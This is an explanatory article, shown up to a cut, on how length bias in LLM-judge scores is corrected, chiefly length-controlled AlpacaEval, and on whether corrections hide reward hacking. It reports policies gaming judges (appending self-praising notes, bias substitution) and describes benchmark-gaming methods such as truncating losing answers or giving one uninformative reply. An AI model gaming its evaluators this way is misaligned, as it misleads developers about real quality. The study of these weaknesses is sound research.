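# Does statistical debiasing of automatic judge scores remove reward hacking or hide it?

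## How automatic judges score answers and how the scores are corrected

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers use LLM judges because open-ended requests, such as writing an email or explaining a diagnosis, have no answer key, and paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the method, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

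Many organisations now use automatic judges alongside or instead of human reviewers, although the judges' faults are well known. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Google guidance warning that judges favour longer answers and give undue weight to grammar and formatting. Benchmark builders have responded by correcting the scores. A correction is any statistical adjustment that aims to remove the influence of a feature such as length from a judge's score. It may remove the bias, remove credit for real quality as well, or leave the bias somewhere less visible, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

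### What a judge reads and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model given a particular prompt. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the model receives the material to be evaluated along with a context, usually a prompt template, and generates a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

In pairwise scoring, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Benchmark builders often compare every model with the same baseline model and report the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. In single-answer scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, for instance from 1 to 10, sometimes using a rubric or a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single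 grades can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift when the judge changes.

Neither form separates what an answer contains from how it looks. Part of the reason is probably the records of human choices from which models learn what a good answer is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 such records from the training data of several reward models, which are models trained to predict which answers people prefer. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A model can learn from this to reward lists, whether or not the lists were what people liked. It can learn to reward length in the same way, because thorough answers tend to be long, and it can also learn to reward jargon and an agreeable tone. This evidence concerns reward models. The training data for commercial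 judges is not public, but the paper found that they over-reward several of the same features.

Length can have a large effect on judges' choices. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges compared news summaries, the longer one won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% once all summaries had to fit a length budget.

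### Three families of correction

The most elaborate correction is regression. The analyst fits a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from several inputs, such as which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and perhaps how hard the prompt is. The fit attributes part of the verdict to each input. The analyst then sets the length difference to zero and uses the formula to predict the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) built the best-known version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The same kind of formula can include other features, such as the use of lists.

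Stratification corrects for length without a formula. The analyst sorts the prompts into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate in each group, and averages the two with equal weight. A stricter version compares only answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this by matching each answer with a baseline answer from the same length interval. The method fails when a group is nearly empty. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, includes a length-matched check on 516 questions, but for four of the models only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, too few to conclude much.

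A fixed penalty is cruder and easier to follow. The scorer chooses an amount in advance and subtracts it for each extra word or character, using the same amount for every model. Anyone can therefore work out the deduction for a longer answer before writing it. The right amount is hard to choose, because too small a penalty leaves some of the bias in place and too large a penalty takes points away for useful detail.

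### One set of numbers, two explanations

Suppose a model wins 60% of prompts when its answer is longer than the baseline's and 40% when its answer is shorter, and suppose its answer is longer on 90% of prompts. The raw win rate is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%.

A stratified correction gives the two groups equal weight, so the length-balanced win rate is (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%, which removes the model's lead. Logistic regression, the standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, gives the same result if its only inputs are the model and which answer is longer. The odds of winning are 3 to 2 with the longer answer and 2 to 3 with the shorter one, so the fit attributes the whole difference to length and none to the model. The result of a penalty depends on its size. Moving 10 percentage points from the longer answer to the shorter one also produces 50%, but moving 20 points produces 0.9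 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%, which makes the model look worse than the baseline.

Is 50% the fair figure? That depends on why the longer answers win.

Perhaps the evaluated model's answers win because they are padded. The two models write equally good answers, but the evaluated model adds filler on nine prompts out of ten, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of content. The whole lead then comes from the judge's bias toward longer answers, and the correct win rate is 50%.

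Suppose instead that length doesn't affect the judge's choices. The prompts might be medical questions where a full answer includes a needed step, such as checking for a drug interaction. The evaluated model includes this step and the baseline omits it on 90% of prompts, and the roles are reversed on the other 10%. The answer with the step is longer, but it wins 60% of the time because it is better. The evaluated model again wins 60% of the time when its answer is longer, 40% when it is shorter, and 58% overall. This time the raw 58% is right, and the correction removes a real advantage, which is called overcorrection.

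In causal inference, a mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Length mediates the model's effect on the score when the model pads an answer, but when it adds a needed step, the step is the mediator and the extra length is a by-product. The step is also a confounder of length and score because it affects both, which makes them correlated even though length itself doesn't influence the judge.

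Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in some places and an undesirable mediator in others. "Mediator" fits the comparison of models better, because a confounder would have to influence which model wrote the answer. Length cannot do that, since both models answer every prompt and the length comes afterwards. Adjusting for length therefore changes the measurement from how often a model wins to how often it would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

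Epidemiologists know this problem well. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that adjusting for a mediator biases an estimate of the total effect, and that adjusting for something downstream of the mediator causes part of the same bias. If the entire effect runs through the mediator, adjusting for it leaves no effect. In the constructed example, length tracks the needed step perfectly, so the lead shrinks to zero. Adjustment can also make an effect look larger. In their simulation of education and breast cancer, adjusting for smoking changed the risk difference from 2 percentage points to 13. They add that such bias exists only relative to the effect one wants to estimate, so a reader who wants the equal-length comparison may have reason to adjust.

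More verdicts of the same kind would not show whether to use the adjusted or the unadjusted score. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, drew seven causal diagrams that could each have produced the same correlations between birth weight, current weight and blood pressure. The adjusted figure is correct under some of the diagrams and the unadjusted figure under others, and choosing between the diagrams requires background knowledge.

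Experiments can supply some of that knowledge. Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. All three judges they tested rated the padded answer higher at least some of the time. Hu and colleagues found that pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, while asking the model for more detail raised it. They concluded that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. The two results are compatible, since verbatim repetition is easy to spot and a reworded list can pass for new information. If real judges respond to both padding and substance, the fair figure in the example lies between 50% and 58%.

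Checking the judge's scores against a second measure can also help. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) suppressed an internal direction linked to empathy in Google's Gemma model and had GPT-4o rate the replies. The rating for cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 points. With length and prompt held fixed, the drop was only 0.13 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. A separate classifier that does not reward length still showed a drop after the adjustment, so the paper based its claim on the classifier.

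Adjustment makes scores less precise, even where it is the right choice. In the constructed example with 800 prompts, the shorter group contains only 80 of them but makes up half of the balanced score, so the standard error rises from about 1.7 to about 2.9 percentage points. Regression has this problem too. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, the regression estimate is sound only if every model produces some long and some short answers, and AlpacaEval does not check that.

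### When the score becomes a target

In the example, the models wrote their answers before anyone scored them. But developers also use scores to improve models, and then the answers change in response to the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the danger with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high score usually goes with good quality early in training, but strong optimization pushes the model towards answers unlike those the scorer learned from, and surface features dominate the scores of those answers.

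The simplest way to optimize a score is best-of-N: the model writes N answers to a prompt, the judge or reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes it. The policy, meaning the model under training, writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a separate value model estimates what score to expect, answers that beat the estimate become more likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and, in the account given in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), gives each one an advantage of

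(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so subtracting an equal amount from every answer's score changes nothing. A correction affects the outcome only if it treats long answers differently from short ones. A fixed penalty on length already does this. A corrected win rate measures a whole model, so a developer can use it to choose among finished models but has to convert it into a per-answer adjustment before training on it. Dubois and colleagues suggested using their correction in training but did not test it there.

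Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and define reward hacking as average bias rising while average true quality stays flat or falls. They used GRPO to train a small model against judges to which they had added one known bias each, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. In six of eight runs, the judge's score kept rising while the score without the added bonus stalled or fell. Hacking began soonest when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers early in training, with onset ranging from step 68 to step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and the added biases did not include length, though length does often accompany good answers. A length correction tries to subtract only one part of the bias. The model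 can still exploit any reward for tone or self-praise, and if it shifts to doing so with no gain in true quality, the result is bias substitution.

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model usually raises true quality at first and then lowers it. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they used a large reward model in place of true human judgement and optimized against smaller, imperfect ones. For best-of-N, true quality followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original) and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

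A corrected score therefore raises two questions: whether it ranks finished models more nearly by the quality of their answers, and whether a policy trained or selected against it improves rather than just finding another feature to exploit. Better ranking does not guarantee that the score is safer to optimize, because a regression describes how length and verdicts were related in existing answers, and a policy under training can change that relationship.

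## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: predicting the verdict at equal length

Regression corrections for LLM judges began with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers built as a quick development test for Alpaca, their instruction-following model. The original version randomized the order in which the judge saw the two answers but did not correct for length. Dubois and colleagues explain that human annotators had shown a similar preference for long answers, so the designers saw no need to remove it from the judge. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and developers could raise their scores with longer answers in ways that human voters would probably not have rewarded. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, the corrected score, called the length-controlled (LC) win rate, has been the default since 12 March 2024, and the raw win rate is still shown.

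### The benchmark

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from five older collections, most of them simple requests in English such as "How did US states get their names?" The evaluated model answers each one, and its answer is compared with one from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo (gpt4_1106_preview). The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, picks the better answer by outputting a single token. The software uses the token probabilities to score how likely the judge is to prefer the evaluated model's answer, so a verdict can count as 0.7 of a win. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage.

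A raw win rate lies between 0 and 100, a model compared with itself scores 50, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70. Dubois and colleagues wanted a correction that kept these properties, which rules out most simple fixes, such as dividing the score by the answer's length.

### The regression, term by term

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that m's answer wins is

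logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b × tanh((length_m − length_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability.

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of the evaluated model over the baseline.

The second term represents the effect of length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by s, the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function then limits the result to between −1 and 1, because the authors expected each additional stretch of text to matter less than the one before. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how strongly the verdicts on that model follow length.

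The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. If GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger at coding than at other tasks, for instance, coding prompts are harder to win. Here γ_x is how hard instruction x is to win, and ψ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues included the term mainly to make the other estimates more precise.

To get the LC win rate, the analyst deletes the length term and averages the remaining predictions over all 805 instructions:

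LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

This example uses an invented model with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and ignores the instruction term. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is about 55%. At two standard deviations the chance is 59%, and at three it is only 60%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or about 40%. This last figure is extrapolated from verdicts on answers whose lengths differed, without the judge reading any equal-length pairs to produce it.

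The first stage of fitting estimates the 805 difficulty values with a joint regression over all models on the leaderboard, holding ψ_m − ψ_b at 1. The second stage keeps those values fixed and fits θ, φ and ψ separately for each model from its own 805 verdicts. Cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients guard against overfitting, and the penalty on φ also weakens an attack in which a developer truncates answers. Because the fits are separate, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. The tradeoff is that the difficulty values become slightly outdated.

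Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so the corrected score keeps the symmetry of the raw one. The same coefficients can predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

### The controlled direct effect

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and aim to estimate a controlled direct effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, defines this effect as the average change in an outcome when the exposure changes and the mediator is held at the same level for everyone. In AlpacaEval, the exposure is which model wrote the answer, the outcome is the verdict, and the mediator is held at a length difference of zero. Since the baseline scores 50 against itself, the LC win rate minus 50 is the estimated effect of replacing the baseline with the evaluated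 model at equal length.

According to the same review, that reading requires that nothing confound the link between exposure and outcome or the link between mediator and outcome. AlpacaEval rules out confounding of the exposure-outcome link by design, because both models answer the same instructions.

The second condition is much harder to satisfy. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* states that, among cases with the same exposure and the same background characteristics, the level of the mediator must be essentially random. For AlpacaEval, this means that when one model answers equally difficult instructions, the length of each answer must be unrelated to anything else the judge values. The needed step in the earlier medical example violates this condition. The instruction term can account for some differences between prompts, but the regression has no measure of what an individual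 answer contains.

A further assumption, consistency, is that an answer of a given length would receive the same verdict however it reached that length. But a model can shorten an answer by cutting filler or by cutting its only worked example, and a competent judge should react differently to the two. "The same model at equal length" is therefore vague until someone specifies how the length changes.

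The length chosen for the comparison can also matter. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when exposure and mediator interact, the controlled direct effect depends on the level of the mediator. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, writes answers that average 2,049 characters on AlpacaEval. A model that writes excellent short answers might have little to add at that length, and might compare better against a terser baseline. The regression includes the difference between the two lengths but not the lengths themselves, so it cannot detect this effect.

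If these conditions fail, the LC win rate can no longer be interpreted causally. It may still be a useful score, but that has to be tested.

### Asking models to write more or less

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval first tests whether a developer could move the score just by changing the prompt. It tells six models either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the verbose one. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

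The other models give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Change (points) | LC win rate, concise to verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt4_1106_preview (baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| gpt4_0613 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
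| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| alpaca-7b | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues summarize the experiment with a normalized standard deviation, which falls from 25% to 10% after the correction. Normalizing makes the correction look more effective, because the weaker models have higher LC win rates, so the same gap in points is proportionally smaller. In percentage points, the correction nearly eliminated the effect of the prompt for Mixtral and cut it by three quarters for the baseline. It removed only a small part of the effect for Claude 2.1 and gpt4_0613, and the gap grew for the two weakest models.

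*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that the LC win rate was still somewhat sensitive to length. It tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. Scaling those limits up and down moved the model's LC win rate between 23% and 29%. At the best setting, it matched Mistral Medium, a stronger model.

Some of this movement may be legitimate, since added detail can improve an answer. Working out how far the score should move requires judging the answers independently of the regression.

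Hu and colleagues collected such judgements. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions with a concise prompt, a detailed prompt and a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. People and the judge compared these answers with the usual baseline answers, and then with baseline answers that GPT-4 had written to fall in the same 200-word length interval.

| GPT-4 prompt | Judge, raw | LC win rate | Judge, matched lengths | People, usual baseline | People, matched lengths |
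|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues compared the LC win rate with the human votes on the usual baseline. The two differ by 24 points for the concise answers and 17 for the enhanced ones, while the raw win rate stays within about 5 points of the human figure throughout. They concluded that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

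That comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the correction, which is meant to predict verdicts at equal length and so should differ from votes on answers of unequal length. The matched-length columns are a better test, and the LC win rate does much better there, differing from the judge's own matched-length verdicts by about 7, 1 and 8 points. But at least for this model, the correction moved all three scores in the right direction and too far. The clearest case is the enhanced answers, which lost their lead although people and the judge still preferred them at matched lengths. This evidence is limited, since a baseline answer written to a word count may be better or worse than one GPT-4 would have written freely.

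### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The better-known argument for the LC win rate is its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and where models are rated from those votes. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. The difference had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. A simpler correction, which divided the win rate by a function of the average length difference, reached 0.96.

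The correction changed many models' rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, gpt4_0613, averaged only 1,140 characters per answer. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model entered with best-of-16 sampling, averaged 2,616 characters. Its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped 8 places. Guanaco-13b lost only half a percentage point but dropped 12 places, because scores near the bottom of the leaderboard are close together and many of its neighbours gained. Proprietary models generally moved up. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's length bias, intentionally or not.

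Agreement with the Arena may not show that a score is free of length bias, because people often prefer longer answers too, and the early 2024 Arena ranking did not correct for style. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, introduced a style correction only that August. In annotations that the AlpacaEval team collected from 16 crowd-workers, the longer answer won 64% of the time when the two clearly differed in length. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority human choice in 62.2% of cases, while a single human annotator matched it in 65.7%. The team suspected that its annotation process had caused much of this preference, and Arena voters may behave differently.

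More recent evidence supports this. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare answers of deliberately different quality, and in 99.3% of the pairs the better answer was also longer. When the researchers regenerated answers so that the better ones were shorter, the share of votes for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They do not attribute the whole drop to length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a word count may change its quality.

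If Arena voters share this preference, the judge that agrees with them best is one that favors length as much as they do. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is then evidence that the LC ranking is closer to the voters' ranking, which makes it useful as a cheap forecast. It is not evidence that the correction removed the preference for length, or that a judge should have no such preference. The rise may also have another cause. Models tuned to score well with AlpacaEval's judge tended to write long answers, and the tuning may have inflated their scores in other ways too. Lowering the scores of models that write long answers would then bring the ranking closer to the Arena's even if length itself had little influence on the scores.

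"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" calls the Arena a "silver standard" that probably has biases of its own, and defends it as the largest public source of human evaluations. The paper acknowledges that the correction was tested on one benchmark, with fairly simple English instructions and a single judge prompt, and it describes the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption about what the reader wants to know. The correction does not address other known faults, such as a judge's preference for its own answers, although the ranking of five models stayed the same when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval documentation describes the length bias as only "partially mitigated" and advises against using the benchmark for important decisions such as whether to release a model.

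### Later checks against human rankings

The correlation has not been as high with other sets of models. *Auto-Arena* (2024) found a correlation of 0.82 between LC win rates and the Arena's English-language ratings, about the same as for MT-Bench, an older benchmark with no length correction. The comparison covered only nine models, so one or two changes in rank would have shifted the correlation considerably.

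*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) used a style-corrected Arena ranking restricted to difficult English prompts. On a measure of agreement with this ranking that accounts for statistical uncertainty, LC AlpacaEval scored 83.8%. Arena-Hard-Auto, which the paper introduces, scored 94.4%, or 98.6% with its own style correction. The restriction to difficult prompts favours Arena-Hard-Auto, which is built from such prompts. The paper gives no figure for raw AlpacaEval, so the comparison does not show whether length control helped.

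*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared AlpacaEval's raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates with a style-controlled Arena ranking from April 2025. Over 23 models, the correlation was 0.761 for the raw win rate and 0.746 for the LC one. With so few models the difference is negligible, but the advantage the correction had in 2024 is gone. Averaging each ranking with that of IFEval, a benchmark that checks by program whether a model followed precise instructions, partly restored it. The combined correlations were 0.891 with the raw win rate and 0.925 with the LC one.

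The individual scores help explain why length control made so little difference, because it corrected some orderings but introduced errors in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18th in the Arena, trailed 37th-placed Llama 3.3 70B by 32.0% to 39.7% on raw win rate but led by 46.5% to 38.6% after length control. In contrast, Llama 3.1 405B, 22nd in the Arena, beat 74th-placed Gemma 2 9B by 33.6% to 29.1% on raw win rate but lost by 39.2% to 44.9% after length control. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranks highest in the Arena among the 23 models, also fell from first to third after length control.

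Liu and colleagues found that every benchmark of this kind had a lower correlation than at its release, and they suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. The 2024 leaderboard ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to models that won 2% of comparisons, and an imprecise benchmark can still rank most models correctly when they differ that much.

### How researchers use the score

The LC win rate became a standard way to report progress in training. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) compared variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They reported that their combined method raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%, and they used AlpacaEval results to choose between loss functions. Researchers who use the score this way let it influence which models they build,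 although they don't train any model on it directly.

Length control is useful here because DPO tends to lengthen answers. Hu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the answers of three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 by roughly 80 words. When they compared these answers with baseline answers of similar length, the gain in win rate was 16% to 32% smaller than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement remained.

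Researchers have also applied the regression to other tests. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate models trained to adapt their answers to a user's profile. Because they had only 300 test questions, they chose an official variant that drops the instruction term. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% with their method, compared with about 53% with ordinary PPO training. In earlier PPO training against a conventional reward model, the policy had learned to append a short note about how the answer reflected the user's traits, which raised the reward but did little to improve the answer. A length correction does little to prevent this trick because the note adds so little text.

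By 2026 some papers were reporting raw and LC win rates side by side, including *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on another variant of DPO. This lets readers see how much of a result depends on the length adjustment.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used length control to check particular claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged ten newer models on AlpacaEval, and the study ranked the models by raw win rate. It then repeated the contested comparisons, once using only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and once using a logistic regression evaluated at zero length difference.

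Surprisingly, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model wrote longer answers, but the judges still preferred it after either length adjustment. On raw win rate, every judge also ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After length control, the winner depended on the judge and the method. Gemini and Sonnet preferred Opus on prompts where the two models' answers were similar in length.

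In a third comparison, the two adjustments ranked the models differently even with the same judge. Haiku preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the length-matched prompts, but the regression put Flash ahead, by 86.3% to 85.4%.

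## How corrected win rates can be gamed

AlpacaEval users had proposed two other length corrections by early 2024, and Dubois and colleagues compared them with the regression. The length-balanced win rate, the stratified correction, averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length, so a model that writes more than the baseline loses part of its score.

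| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled (regression) | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

Sensitivity is the normalized standard deviation from the test with concise and verbose prompts. The last column shows how many percentage points higher each corrected score was than the raw one after the researchers cut a model's weak answers down to a few characters.

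The regression does slightly better than the other two corrections on the first two measures. Even the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates fell just short of statistical significance, so the smaller gaps between the corrections could easily be due to chance. The three corrections differ far more clearly under truncation, where the length-normalized score does better than the regression. The regression beats the length-balanced score on every measure. Dubois and colleagues still chose the regression because it estimates a defined quantity and its results behave like win rates.

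Asking a model for more detail can also raise its LC win rate. Some of that gain may be deserved, because extra detail may improve an answer, whereas cutting an answer off after a few characters can't.

### Thin strata

The length-balanced win rate gives each group half the weight, however few prompts it contains. Suppose a model's answer is longer than the baseline's on only 5 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each of those five verdicts can move the final score by 10 percentage points, while each of the other 800 can move it by about 0.06 points.

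Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they judge the same answers again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Between runs, 21.2% of prompts moved between win, tie and loss, but the average score moved by only about one point. From the first run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards the evaluated model and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes nearly cancelled out. At that rate, about one prompt in a group of five would change per rerun, with few other changes to offset it. The rate depends heavily on the judge. On AlpacaEval, Ayyagari measured flip rates from 0.24% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

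Stricter length matching makes the groups smaller still. *reWordBench* (2025) compared answers obtained by using two reward models for selection or training, one of which had been trained to score more consistently. To check that length did not explain the results, the researchers kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. The more consistent reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. The standard error is roughly 3 to 5 points, so the 52% is compatible with no difference, and the other two results are convincing only if their samples were close to 250 pairs.

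When a group contains only a few answers, random changes in it can raise or lower the score, but a developer who chooses which answers go into the group can raise it. If the five longer answers are the model's best and the other 800 are a few characters each, the length-balanced score is close to 50%, even though the model has answered almost nothing.

### The truncation test

Dubois and colleagues tried to game the corrected win rate by cutting each of GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The edited answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Their corrected win rate was 25.9% when the regression had no penalty on the length coefficient, and 12.2% with the penalty that AlpacaEval uses. A developer could do the same by first running the judge privately to see which answers lose.

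A constructed example with 100 prompts shows where the extra credit comes from. The model keeps 10 full answers, each as long as the baseline's, and wins 90% of those comparisons. It truncates the other 90 answers and wins 1% of them. The raw win rate is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1% = 9.9%.

Short length now predicts losing almost perfectly. Only the ten good verdicts are at equal length, so the regression estimates the model's general advantage θ as ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, ignoring the difficulty term. It attributes the 90 losses to length, with a coefficient φ of about 6.8. Removing the length term gives a corrected win rate of logistic(2.2), or about 90%.

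The regression effectively assumes that the 90 truncated answers would have done as well as the ten full ones if they had been longer. But the developer truncated them because they were going to lose, which breaks the condition that an answer's length be unrelated to anything else the judge values.

The length-balanced score fails in a similar way. If the ten full answers are slightly longer than the baseline's, the score is (90% + 1%) / 2 = 45.5%. This is close to the published score of about 44.5% (a raw 3.7% plus a gain of 40.8 points). Truncation cannot push the length-balanced score much above 50%, because the truncated answers always make up half of it, whereas the regression without a penalty has no such limit.

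The length-normalized score is the hardest of the three to inflate this way. It divides the model's whole win rate by one number, regardless of which answers won, so a very low win rate stays low. The published gain implies that it rose from 3.7% to about 7.3%.

Regularization, the defence that AlpacaEval uses, adds a penalty for a large φ when fitting the regression. The fit then explains as much as it can by the model's general advantage before it turns to length. In the constructed example, these are the results of holding φ at different values and refitting θ:

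| Length coefficient φ | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| 6.8 (no penalty) | 90% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 0 | 9.9% |

At φ = 0 the attack gains nothing, but the score is no longer corrected for length. A stronger penalty protects better against truncation but corrects less for padding. Dubois and colleagues chose a weak penalty, which they report had an imperceptible effect on non-adversarial models. With that penalty, the truncated answers' corrected score was still more than three times their raw score.

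These gains compare two scores for the same truncated answers, but a developer would care more about whether truncated answers score higher than the originals. For GPT-4, they probably would not have. The paper does not name the version it truncated, but every GPT-4 version in its published ranking had an LC win rate of at least 30.2%, above the 25.9% that truncation achieved even without the penalty. A weaker model has less to lose by truncating, but it also has fewer answers that beat the baseline. The test therefore shows that the correction can raise the score of worse answers far above the judge's original score, but not whether truncation was ever a practical way to climb the leaderboard.

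The same pattern could arise without any intent to cheat. If a model gives short refusals to requests it would handle badly, those refusals lose, and the regression would attribute some of the losses to length.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that giving the same uninformative response to every prompt achieved a raw win rate of 76.9%. Length control raised this to 86.5%, which they attribute to the response being short.

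### Models that always write more

The regression needs both long and short answers from every model, which is an instance of the condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its length-controlled (LC) win rate is an extrapolation.

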